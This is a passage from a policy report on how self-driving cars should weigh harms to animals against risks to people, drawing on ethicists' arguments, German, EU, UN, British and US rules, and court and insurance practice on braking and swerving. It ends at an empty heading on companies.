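A defender of the rule can reply that it should ignore risks below some threshold, say one in 100,000, which would allow firm braking for the cat. People seem to treat small risks differently from certain deaths. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, suggest that many people who would never kill a pedestrian to save five passengers might accept a 1 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. Their example weighs people against people, so it shows that probability matters but not what threshold would be right for a cat.

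The first of the threshold's two problems is scale. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, points out that a choice one driver makes by feel becomes a policy for every car when it is written into their software. If a fleet brakes for ten million cats, each time with a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, about ten people die, although no single manoeuvre came near the threshold. If the limit applied to the whole fleet instead, each car would have to do less for cats as the fleet grew.

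The second problem is that a rule which ignores every risk to people below one in 100,000 would let a car put a person at nearly that much risk to spare a beetle. To prevent this, designers must decide that a beetle justifies less risk than a cat, and a cat perhaps less than a dog. They are then giving animals harm weights and capping the risk that animals can justify. The cap is probably the part of the human-first rule most worth keeping, because it stops large numbers of animals from justifying a large risk to a person.

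### Giving animals some weight

Singer and Tse start from the principle of "equal consideration of similar interests". If a cut hurts a cat about as much as it would hurt a person, the two pains count equally. Lives can still matter unequally, because some beings have a stronger interest in going on living. A planner built on their view could count a cat's death as far less than a human death while giving the cat's pain the same weight as similar human pain. They assume much less in their argument about cars, which they address to anyone who thinks animals matter to some extent.

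Some writers argue that people have always done something wrong in hitting animals they could have avoided by driving more slowly or staying off the road at dusk. Human drivers have a partial excuse because they often can't react in time, but much of that excuse disappears when a car can detect an animal sooner and brake faster. The writers say it would therefore be indefensible for companies to pass up a chance to "greatly reduce animal suffering at little cost to humans". They also worry that if the first automated cars treat animals as human drivers do, the practice will be hard to change later.

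They cite one study estimating that vehicles kill 39,605 medium-sized and large mammals a year in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, and another estimating that they kill 89 to 340 million birds a year in the United States. The American estimate amounts to about 2,300 to 8,700 birds for each of the 39,254 people killed on the country's roads.

In the cat case, whether the car should brake firmly depends on how much a cat's life is worth relative to a person's. If a minor injury counts as 3/1,000 of a death, the break-even value is about 1/250,000. Someone who values a cat's life at 1/10,000 of a person's would want the car to brake firmly, while someone who values it at 1/1,000,000 would not. Singer and Tse give no figure, but it's hard to read them as going below 1/250,000.

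Because they are concerned with suffering, and many struck animals drag themselves off the road and die over hours or days, they say in a footnote that a car that can't avoid hitting an animal should kill it instantly rather than injure it fatally. When a car can't avoid a deer, hard braking protects the people inside but may leave the deer to die slowly. Any moderate weight on animal pain still favours braking, because a 65 mph impact can badly injure people. The footnote could matter more for a squirrel, since partial braking might leave it to die slowly.

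#### Objections

Giving weight to animals can seem to demand too much. Singer and Tse accept that where small animals are abundant and may be able to suffer, ethics would strictly require people to stay off those roads altogether. They think a car should refuse to drive over the millions of crabs that cross roads on Christmas Island during migration, even where doing so is legal. But because nobody would buy a car that often refused to go places, they conclude that ethics in commercial products "cannot get too far ahead of the ethical views" of the buyers, and that companies should begin with animals a car can easily identify. This is a reasonable strategy, but it doesn't settle how much weight animals should get, because the same argument would excuse a company for ignoring harm to cats if its customers didn't care about them.

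They also fear that adding more kinds of animal could make the computation grow exponentially. That seems overstated for planning, because each extra animal adds one term to a cost function. The growth becomes exponential only if the planner models how every animal affects every other. Detecting a small animal in time is the harder problem.

Another objection is that animals matter but duties to people nearly always come first. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, call this "relative dismissal", a term from the philosopher Mary Midgley. They reply that people can often protect animals with little sacrifice, and that harming an animal like a dog takes reasons "well beyond, for example, sheer convenience". This argument rules out driving off over a cat to save ten seconds, but it is less decisive when somebody is following close behind, because even a small risk of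 injury is more than an inconvenience.

Some critics reject non-speciesist AI altogether. Humanize's *Peter Singer Decries AI Speciesism* (2025) says that the kind Singer wants would be "a propaganda machine". The article is about chatbots, but a similar complaint applies to cars, since passengers who don't share Singer's ethics would bear some of the risk. Giving animals no weight is also a moral position, though, and probably a less popular one than giving them some. *Seen but overlooked* finds an apparent consensus that animals' interests count at least somewhat, and cites animal welfare laws as evidence.

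### Who created the risk

Some argue that people who create a risk should bear more of it. A passenger chose to travel and gains from the trip, while a cat or a person standing on the pavement did not choose to be put in danger. Geisslinger and colleagues built a version of this principle into their planner, which gives slightly less weight to road users who caused the danger.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues from the distribution of moral and legal responsibilities that automated vehicles should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in their path "unless they can do so without imposing risks onto others". He thinks even someone who would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one should accept this. He is writing about people and vehicles, but if a car may not endanger others to save a person, it presumably may not do so to save a deer.

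The deer case passes this test, since the next lane is empty and changing lanes mainly endangers the car's own occupants. Staying in the lane may even be worse for others, because a struck deer sometimes goes through the windshield of an oncoming vehicle. But no sensor can establish with certainty that a lane is empty. Read literally, Lawlor's condition would forbid changing lanes if there were a one-in-a-billion chance of an undetected motorcycle. The strict human-first rule has the same defect, and Lawlor's condition needs the same kind of threshold. The driving-technology company Mobileye uses a similar rule, which, as Berk reports it, requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. That rule also needs a threshold for how unlikely the second crash must be.

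In the cat case, this approach supports braking more clearly than the human-first rule does, because the people at risk aren't bystanders. The car's passengers gain from the trip, and the driver behind chose to follow one second back. But the argument doesn't cover a child in the back seat of either car, who didn't choose the risk.

Responsibility for taking on a risk affects how to divide risk among people, but it doesn't determine how much a cat is worth. If the risk to these people counts for half as much because they took it on, the break-even weight for the cat falls from 1/250,000 to 1/500,000. That matters only to someone whose weight for a cat lies between the two. The weights that people might defend differ by factors of thousands, so the change is comparatively small.

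Some argue that those exposed to a danger without benefiting from it deserve extra protection. This argument is stronger for wild animals than for people, although its supporters do not usually apply it that way. Most passengers are pedestrians on other days, and most pedestrians depend on ambulances and deliveries, so over a lifetime people both impose road risk and benefit from it, while a deer does not benefit from roads.

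### Pets, sentient animals and rare species

So far the cat and the deer have differed only in how dangerous they are to hit. Coghlan and colleagues give three grounds for valuing animals, and each would lead a planner to distinguish between animals differently. An animal can matter in its own right because it is sentient, have a special claim because it depends on people, or matter for the sake of something else, such as biodiversity.

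Sentience determines which animals a planner should consider, but it doesn't distinguish a cat from a deer, since both can suffer. Singer and Tse count all vertebrates and octopuses as sentient, and probably crabs and lobsters, but leave the question open for insects.

Giving more weight to animals that depend on people favours pets such as cats. Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, including Singer and Tse, regard a preference for companion species as a form of speciesism, the belief that a difference in species alone justifies giving one animal's interests more weight. Singer told Berk he worries that programmers will favour people and pets in this way, although he prefers that compromise to no concern for animals at all.

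Part of the preference for pets is easier to defend, because an owner's grief is harm to a person. A planner can count it under H, the harm to people, without changing the weight it gives the animal. Even under a strict human-first rule, there is no reason to ignore that grief. Most owners would gladly drive 80 miles to save their cat, which suggests that grief alone could justify firm braking in the cat case. But when the car brakes, strangers run the risk for the owner's benefit. Counting grief would also give a stray less protection than a pet, although the car can't tell them apart and the two would suffer equally.

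A planner that weighted animals only by conservation value would protect a possum in Sydney and might count killing one in Auckland as a benefit, and few people would want a car that drove that way. Singer and Tse note that possums are protected native animals in Australia, while people in New Zealand regard them as a threat to the forests, and a company there is developing drones to poison them. The value of a rare species is a good reason for extra care, but it hardly affects the deer case, because the car should change lanes even for a common deer. It matters more for how fast to drive through the habitat of an endangered subspecies such as Florida's Key deer, and a company can set those speeds on a map without teaching the car to recognise the animal.

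### Occupants against pedestrians

Nyholm and Smids imagine a truck that leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian. Counting lives favours swerving, but Lawlor's principle rules out swerving because it would move the danger onto someone outside the car.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) describes two principles drawn from trolley problems. They seem to conflict when a truck will kill a car's passengers unless the car swerves and kills a pedestrian. Philippa Foot thought it worse to kill one person than to let five die. The car would kill the pedestrian by swerving but would at most let the passengers die by staying in its lane, so Foot's distinction protects the pedestrian. Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm can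 allow a killing when the same event kills one person and saves a larger number, provided the death isn't a means of saving them. Leaving the truck's path saves the passengers, and the pedestrian's death does nothing to help, so Kamm's principle seems to permit the swerve.

The example mixes two issues, how many people are at risk and whether they are occupants, because there are more people inside the car than outside it. With only one passenger, the numbers are equal and Kamm's principle gives no reason to swerve. The remaining argument for swerving is that a car may favour its occupants because they are its occupants.

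The best argument for that claim is that a company owes its passengers special care, an obligation Keeling mentions as something that might matter. Companies surely owe passengers good brakes, seat belts and careful driving. But special duties usually require people to spend their own effort or money, and seldom allow them to shift a danger onto a stranger. A parent may rescue her own child from a river first, but she may not push someone else's child in to do it. Similarly, pedestrians would have little sympathy for a taxi driver who mounted the pavement to spare a passenger.

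Another argument is commercial. Singer and Tse predict in *Self Driving Cars* that buyers in an unregulated market will look for cars that minimise the risk to themselves, even if that greatly increases the risk to pedestrians. Such demand would put pressure on companies, but it would not justify how they respond. The title of Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* refers to an older example. A bull bar is a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle, for instance when it hits a kangaroo, but makes an impact more dangerous for a pedestrian. People who fit one shift risk from themselves to strangers without facing any dilemma.

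Treating everyone's injuries equally requires little sacrifice from occupants. Himmelreich notes that at low speeds, hitting a pedestrian may kill them, while hitting a wall would only injure the passenger. A planner that gives both people equal weight would therefore often steer into the wall at 25 mph, because the expected harm is lower. Occupants sacrifice even less in ordinary driving. When Tolksdorf and colleagues' simulated planner minimised everyone's average risk, the car's own risk rose by less than 9 percent.

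Equal weights also handle lopsided risks better than a ban on endangering others. Suppose the truck will certainly kill a lone passenger, and swerving carries a 1 percent chance of killing the pedestrian. Under a strict reading of Lawlor's condition, the car must still stay in its lane. A planner with equal weights would swerve unless the pedestrian's risk were about as high as the passenger's. Someone who gives weight to the passenger's choice to travel might set a lower limit on the pedestrian's risk, such as 50 percent, which seems a more reasonable way to respect the bystander than refusing every transfer of risk.

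### Whether dilemma cases bear on real driving

Several philosophers and engineers think that cases like the truck are misleading. Goodall warned in 2014 that there was "no obvious way to effectively encode complex human morals in software". In a later paper he turned against trolley problems as a model. According to Himmelreich, Goodall objected that they offer only two options, assume certainty about outcomes and surroundings, and rarely happen.

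Nyholm and Smids add that in the trolley problem one person must decide immediately, whereas many people decide in advance how a car will behave and can take any consideration into account. Trolley problems also leave out who is responsible for the danger. They write that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". In their truck example, the car has no certain information about how heavy the truck is, whether its driver will steer back, or whether the pedestrian will jump clear.

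Himmelreich doubts that such a case can easily arise. A car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit will probably not kill its own passenger, and one moving fast enough to kill everyone involved will probably have too little control to choose. He doesn't object that such cases are rare, since rare events become certain over enough miles, and he admits that his argument depends on engineering facts he can't settle. The deer scene suggests that he is partly wrong, because a car at 65 mph can have room to steer but not to stop.

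*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* goes further and argues that the best emergency stop resolves all such cases in practice. That is good advice at city speeds with nobody behind, but it is wrong in the deer case, where changing lanes is safer for everyone, and in the cat case, where the emergency stop creates the danger.

Himmelreich wants ethicists to study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view. He suggests that a car about to slow down should consider, among other questions, whether there is "another car close behind that might not expect us to slow down". The cat case raises the same question, which supports his view that moral questions arise in everyday driving. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, makes a similar point in Berk's article, saying that the trade-off between safety and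 speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles".

Keeling defends dilemma cases by comparing them to the ideal gas law. No real gas is ideal, but the law describes real gases well because it isolates how pressure, volume and temperature are related. He argues that dilemmas isolate what matters morally in the same way. In one case, a motorcyclist skids towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. If only minimising harm mattered, the car would have to ram him. Most people would say that it may brake, so something besides the amount of harm must count, and a planner that scores only expected harm leaves it out.

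Keeling concedes that engineers can't use answers to trolley problems as instructions, partly because the problems assume a certainty that a car never has and partly because much driving software learns from examples instead of following rules. But a principle can help people judge a network's driving even if nobody programmed it into the network. Keeling replies to the objection about risk by separating how bad an outcome is from how likely it is. A planner needs a value for how bad each outcome is before it can weigh outcomes by probability, and dilemma cases help set that value.

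This reply works only if the second step is simple multiplication, and the cat case casts doubt on that. Many people will say that a car should not kill one person to save a million cats, or any number of cats. In an expected-harm formula, that answer makes a human death infinitely worse than a cat's, so even a one-in-a-million risk of killing a person outweighs the cat's life, and the car must not brake firmly. Yet most of the same people would want it to brake. They may be inconsistent, or they may think, as Nyholm and Smids do, that a risk of death is a different kind of thing from a death. Either way, few of them would want a car whose designer multiplied weights taken from the dilemma by probabilities taken from real driving.

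## What laws, courts and insurers already prescribe

Germany and the European Union already require automated vehicles to put human life first. The oldest of these rules is also the most explicit about animals.

### Germany's ethics rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life "top priority" in unavoidable hazards and requires vehicles to be programmed to accept damage to animals or property "if this means that personal injury can be prevented".

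The commission had doubts about this rule because damage to property can hurt people later, for example if a car hits a road tanker and causes an oil spill, or cuts the power to a whole city. To minimise injuries fully, a planner would have to forecast such consequences, and no car could do that. The commission kept the simple rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

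A separate passage on animal welfare ranks some animals above property, which rule 7 and the other numbered rules do not. Where personal injury can be ruled out, the commission wanted protecting "highly developed animals" always to take priority over avoiding "simple (calculable) damage to property". It reasoned that animals are sentient and that German law gives them a separate status, although it still applies property rules to them.

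Suppose an empty robotaxi can avoid hitting a dog at night only by scraping an empty parked car, at a cost of $20,000. Under the commission's order, the robotaxi should scrape the car if nobody could get hurt.

The commission's order works badly when there are small risks to people. Suppose scraping the car to avoid the dog also carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody. Because a person could be hurt, the order favors hitting the dog. But US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, which makes avoiding a one-in-a-million risk worth about $13. A designer who accepted the commission's order and also used ordinary safety budgets would rank saving the dog above saving $20,000, avoiding the tiny risk above saving the dog, and saving $20,000 above avoiding the tiny risk. The commission avoids this circular ranking only because it always prefers damage to property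 over injury to people, however small the risk. No carmaker could follow that literally, since there is always another safety feature to buy.

"Highly developed" is also undefined. It surely covers dogs and deer and excludes beetles, but a programmer would have to guess about pigeons and frogs.

#### People against people

In Rule 8, the commission declines to rank one human life against another. It says such decisions depend on the situation and on unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". It also notes that a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but that a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not culpable. A programmer has to decide in advance, before there are any special circumstances that could excuse the choice.

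Rule 9 is more definite. It prohibits any distinction based on age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Yet it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The commission reconciles the ban on offsetting with this allowance by considering when the choice is made. Before a crash, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

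Whether a planner meets the commission's condition of equal risk reductions for everyone depends on what it is compared with. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that a planner which minimises average risk puts a little more risk on the car, and so on its occupants, than a selfish planner does. If both planners were much safer than human drivers, the occupants and everyone else would still be safer than in today's traffic. The commission asks for a "positive balance of risks" compared with human driving, which suggests that human driving is the baseline for this condition too, but equal reductions for everyone would still be hard to achieve.

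Under the last sentence of Rule 9, people who help to create mobility risks, including a car's occupants, "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". If a truck heads for a car with five passengers, the car therefore may not swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. But the commission also refuses to require occupants to sacrifice themselves. It imagines a car on a hillside road that must either drive over a cliff or head towards children playing in its path. The children did nothing to create the risk, so the car may not sacrifice them, but the driver has no duty to die. The commission asks whether a programmer should make this choice at all, and does not settle the question.

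It also failed to agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. It considered it reasonable to save as many as possible, and recommended more study.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Germany's ethical rules for automated driving were guidelines. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that on 23 August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement them. A statute followed in 2021. According to the German Federal Government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, it aimed to move driverless vehicles beyond testing into regular operation, at first within fixed areas.

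Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the vehicle can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each interest is, giving human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not give them different weight based on personal characteristics.

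The section leaves out important parts of the commission's list. It doesn't mention animals. A German lawyer could still argue that a dog is more important than a bumper, because animal protection has been a constitutional goal of the state since 2002, but somebody would have to make that argument to the approval authority. The section gives top priority to human life, whereas the commission's rule 7 also covered injury. It therefore doesn't expressly rank a person's broken arm against a dog's life, though hardly anyone doubts that preventing the broken arm comes first. It also omits the commission's ban on sacrificing uninvolved people.

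A programmer can apply the ban on personal characteristics by leaving age and sex out of the cost function, as Geisslinger and colleagues did. The ban is harder to apply to a network that learns from human driving, because nobody specified which factors affect its decisions. It covers only situations where someone will be at risk whatever the car does, so it still allows a car to slow down because the pedestrians ahead are children.

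### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for EU approval of driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The regulation is in force, and the European Commission amended it in March 2026.

Its 2022 wording requires a vehicle to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". Like the German statute, it rules out any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also provides that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside".

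That rule is probably the most useful one in these texts for a programmer. In a cost function, the harm weight for people outside the vehicle must be at least as high as the weight for occupants. The selfish version of Tolksdorf's planner would break the rule. The collective and altruistic versions would comply, because the rule still allows a car to favour people outside over its occupants. For shuttles and robotaxis, at least, EU law has therefore settled much of the question of whether to favour occupants or people outside, on which the Moral Machine found only a weak public preference.

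This rule doesn't settle the truck case. If it means that every life has equal weight, five passengers outweigh one pedestrian and the car may swerve. If it means that the car must not shift danger from its occupants to someone outside, the car must stay in its lane. The German commission's rule 9 clearly forbids the swerve, so the two rules could conflict.

The vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" also take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The regulation doesn't specify how much weight to give vulnerability, and a planner whose harm model predicts worse injuries for pedestrians than for drivers arguably already takes it into account.

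#### A cat in front of a shuttle

The regulation's list of things a vehicle must detect includes motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and "obstacles (e.g. debris, lost cargo)", but not animals. The list is only illustrative, however, and a sensible authority would expect a vehicle on rural roads to respond to a moose.

One clause sets a numerical limit that affects small animals. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle meant to carry standing or unrestrained passengers may not exceed 2.4 m/s² of combined braking and sideways acceleration. In the earlier case of a cat 20 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 25 mph, a shuttle bus with people standing would need 26 metres to stop at 2.4 m/s² and would reach the cat at 12 mph. At 4 m/s², it would stop 4 metres short of the cat.

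The shuttle may exceed the braking limit where the risk to occupants and other road users makes it appropriate, for instance in an emergency operation. The regulation defines an emergency operation as prompt action to limit harm to "human health or property damage". A pet cat is property, so braking hard to avoid one could qualify. A stray has no owner, so on a literal reading the shuttle should stay within the limit even if it hits the cat. The drafters surely didn't intend this distinction. They were thinking about passengers falling over, which is a good reason for a limit, and didn't consider animals.

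#### The 2020 expert group

In 2020, before the regulation, an expert group convened by the European Commission recommended a different approach. The group doubted that rules could specify what a car should do in each unavoidable crash. It wanted designers to distribute risk fairly in all driving, and in particular to reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. A car's behaviour in a crash would be acceptable if it followed from that distribution of risk.

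This approach suits planners, which have no separate program for dilemmas. It also avoids the circularity in the German ranking, because weights allow something else to outweigh a very small risk to a person. But the recommendations aren't binding, and they contain no weights, so a company can't check whether it has complied.

### Testing the rules on cases

The table applies the German and EU texts to situations from earlier in this report and to the scraped car. The entries are interpretations, since no court seems to have applied any of these rules to an automated vehicle in such a case.

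| Situation | German Ethics Commission | Road Traffic Act, section 1e | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer ahead, next lane empty | change lanes | change lanes | change lanes |
| Cat ahead, another driver one second behind | don't brake firmly, if read strictly | the same, if read strictly | the same, if read strictly |
| Cat beside a stopped car whose passengers want to leave | wait, by implication | no clear answer | no clear answer |
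| Dog ahead, empty parked car beside it | scrape the parked car | depends on how "important" a dog is | no rule |
| Ten dogs against one dog | no rule | probably spare the ten, to reduce harm | no rule |
| Truck ahead, pedestrian on the pavement | don't swerve | no clear answer | depends on the meaning of "subordinated" |

All three texts give a clear answer only in the first row, where the safest choice for people also saves the deer.

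In the second row, the texts have the same gap as the strict human-first rule, because none of them sets a threshold for small risks. An approval authority would almost certainly not read "highest priority" so literally that a car could never brake firmly for a cat. But a company has to decide for itself whether to accept a risk of one in a million for a cat, or one in 100,000 for a dog.

KitKat's death belongs in the third row, because sparing the cat would have meant only a short delay. The German and EU texts deal with conflicts between harms, and a delay isn't a harm. The German commission ranks animals above property but doesn't discuss time. It's hard to see why a cat should rank above a $20,000 repair but not above a ten-second wait.

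None of these rules distinguishes pets from wild animals, but German civil law draws a similar distinction when it sets compensation after an injury. Someone who injures an animal must normally pay for its treatment even if the bill is much higher than the animal's market value, which would not apply to a damaged bicycle. The rule protects owners, so it does not cover wild animals such as foxes.

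### The UN regulation

The United Nations' rules for automated driving come in two versions with matching technical requirements, because countries belong to two different agreements on vehicle standards. Both versions require a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to make a safety case, a documented argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

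Neither version binds anyone yet. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which collects the meeting reports, records that 12 parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted on 24 June 2026 to establish the global technical regulation. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is then expected to begin incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law, and must give notice if it decides it can't.

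The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, would allow countries to recognise one another's approvals. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect on about 30 January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects this in January and says a few manufacturers are already waiting.

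An annex to the draft that experts reviewed in May 2026 lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so a manufacturer should have to show how its car responds to them. Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question to a meeting in July.

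The definition matters because of how such rules measure risk. Under the EU regulation, risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher for occupants and other road users than with a human driver. If the UN text works the same way, a manufacturer could find in testing that its car would kill more dogs and deer than human drivers do, and still have a valid safety case as long as people are no worse off.

Guidance on how to interpret the UN rules may fill part of the gap. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add animals and children to the examples of safety-relevant objects, including those "under the vehicle carriage", where the cat KitKat was. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027. Even with the addition, the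 guidance would have cars look for an animal there but would not specify how long they should wait.

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act does not rank harms. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the statement in the summer of 2025, and the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. No final statement seems to be in force yet.

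A comparison with careful drivers can include animals in a way that the German and EU priorities don't, because careful drivers slow down for them. A programmer could use some of the instructions in Britain's Highway Code almost as they stand. The code says drivers should pass animals slowly, give them plenty of room and be ready to stop. For horses with riders, it recommends a speed below 10 mph and a gap of at least 2 metres. These numbers mostly protect the rider, and the code gives none for dogs or deer.

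### The United States

No federal rule in the United States ranks harms to occupants, other people and animals. In its first policy on automated vehicles, in 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to explain how their systems dealt with ethical considerations, but it dropped this request from the next version in 2017. State laws that allow driverless cars generally require them to obey traffic law, carry insurance and come to a safe stop if something fails, but these requirements don't determine how a car should respond to a deer in the road.

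A few provisions of ordinary state traffic law protect animals. California requires a driver approaching livestock or a ridden horse to slow down or stop as necessary to protect the animal and avoid frightening it, and to obey signals from the person in charge of it. This rule puts the animal's safety ahead of the driver's time in a situation where people's interests do not conflict. A driverless car can comply only if it recognises the animal and understands the person's signals.

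#### Stopping after hitting an animal

Several states have rules, written for human drivers, about what to do after hitting an animal. New York's law covers horses, dogs, cats and cattle. The driver must stop, try to find the owner or a police officer, and take reasonable steps to get the animal help. Massachusetts requires a driver who hits a dog or cat to report it to the owner or the police. California has no such list of animals for drivers, but it requires a driver who damages property to stop and notify the owner. State law treats dogs as personal property, so this duty presumably covers them.

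It isn't obvious who must stop after a collision when the driver's seat is empty. California's law on autonomous vehicles treats whoever activated the system as its operator, which would usually be the company. But the duty to stop applies to the "driver", which the state's vehicle code defines as the person who drives or physically controls the vehicle. Texas addressed this in 2017 by requiring the automated vehicle itself, or any human operator, to carry out the duties that follow a crash. Those duties mainly concern injured people, damaged vehicles and roadside fixtures, so killing a cat may not trigger any of them.

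British law requires drivers to stop after hitting horses, cattle, donkeys, mules, sheep, pigs, goats or dogs, but not cats or deer. Parliament chose animals that were valuable or commonly had an owner who would want to know, so the list is a poor guide to which animals can suffer.

Under the EU regulation, an automated vehicle must try to stop safely after a traffic accident, and it may not resume normal driving until self-checks or a human operator confirm that it is in a safe state. These checks concern the vehicle, so nobody has to look for an animal underneath it. A vehicle that didn't detect the collision wouldn't stop.

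These duties would cost little to build into an automated fleet. The car could stop when it detects contact with an animal, and remote staff could call an animal rescue service, which would satisfy New York's rule better than most drivers do. For a badly injured animal, this could matter more than a small change in harm weights, because it would shorten the suffering that follows a collision.

### Braking and swerving in German courts

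Courts and insurers have judged human drivers' choices about animals for decades. Some of the resulting rules apply directly to automated vehicles, because the European Commission requires these vehicles to follow the traffic rules of the country they drive in.

In Germany, a driver with another vehicle behind may not brake hard without a compelling reason. Courts have disagreed about whether a small animal is a compelling reason, and a driver who stops suddenly for one may have to bear part of the cost if the car behind runs into them. Courts more readily accept braking for a deer. The legal threshold therefore lies somewhere between the size of a squirrel and that of a deer. A programmer who wanted an automated vehicle to follow the rule would need the animal's size, the distance to the following car and an estimate of how a court would rule.

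German partial-cover insurance pays for damage from hitting furred game, which includes deer, boar, foxes and hares. A driver who swerves, misses the animal and damages the car can still claim if the swerve was a reasonable attempt to prevent a collision the policy would have covered. Swerving for a deer usually qualifies. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against a driver who had swerved for a hare, because hitting a hare does so little damage that a sudden swerve at speed was out of proportion. Foxes fall between the two, and in 2007 the same court declined to treat a rental-car driver's swerve for a fox as gross negligence in itself.

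The reasoning can be put as a formula. A swerve is reasonable if

chance that the swerve ends in a crash < cost of hitting the animal ÷ cost of that crash

A deer collision costs about $4,660 on average, according to Toyota's figures. If a failed swerve wrecks a $28,000 car, swerving is reasonable when the risk of crashing is no more than one in six. For a hare that does $500 of damage, the limit is one in 56. The one-in-six limit depends on the price of the car, so it matches the threshold from New Jersey's injury rates only by coincidence.

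This formula doesn't include the hare's death. The court asked how much the hare could damage the car, which an animal's size predicts well. A planner with a harm weight of zero for animals would treat the hare the same way. The formula is more precise than the statutes for automated vehicles, because a programmer can see from it which facts matter and in which direction.

Under German law, a grossly negligent driver used to receive no insurance payment. Since 2008 an insurer may only reduce the payment according to how serious the fault was, so a court can award part of the claim to a driver who swerved to avoid a fox.

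### What American policies pay for

American car insurance treats hitting an animal differently from swerving to avoid one. The standard policy classes "contact with bird or animal" as a comprehensive loss, along with theft and hail. If a driver swerves around a deer and hits a tree, the damage to the car is a collision loss, which a separate part of the policy covers. Drivers with only comprehensive cover get nothing for that damage. Those with both often have a higher deductible for collisions, and the insurer may count the crash as their fault and raise the premium.

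A driver who hits a deer might pay only a deductible, while one who swerves and hits a tree may have to pay for the whole repair. Insurance policies don't tell anyone how to drive, and few people think of their deductible in a second and a half, but the terms favour hitting the deer, as most safety advice does for deer-sized animals. They also favour hitting the animal when swerving would be better, for instance with a moose. Because the terms give insurers and drivers a reason to dispute whether there was an animal at all, they are also one more reason to distrust old claims data on swerving.

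A robotaxi company pays for much of the damage from a collision itself or through a commercial policy, so it cares much more about the total cost of each outcome than about which part of a policy applies.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act covers death, injury and damage to property other than the car itself. An insurer would therefore have to pay if the car hit somebody's dog but not if it hit a wild deer, so the price of insurance gives the manufacturer a small reason to protect the dog but not the deer.

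## Who should set the priorities

The laws leave most of the weights to whoever writes the software. Setting them involves three decisions, which different bodies could make. The first is how to rank harms, for example whether a cat's life counts for more than a passenger's time. The second is how much risk to accept, such as how large a chance of hurting somebody a car may take to spare a dog, or how many cats a fleet may kill in a hundred million miles. The third is which sensors, forecasting methods and speeds to use to carry out the first two decisions.

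The difference between the three is clear when a robotaxi picks up passengers at the kerb, as the car that killed KitKat had just done. Nearly everyone would rank a cat's life above a ten-second wait, but that doesn't settle whether the car should wait ten seconds at every stop in case a cat is underneath. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet makes 500,000 pickups a week and that an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20. Waiting at every pickup would take nearly 1,400 hours a week, worth about $28,000. If the cars waited only after an animal had come close and vanished from view, and that happened at one pickup in 10,000, the waits would total about eight minutes a week, worth about $3. Waiting at every pickup would also save cats that the sensors never saw. Choosing between the policies is a decision about risk, while detecting that a cat has vanished is an engineering problem.

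### The companies

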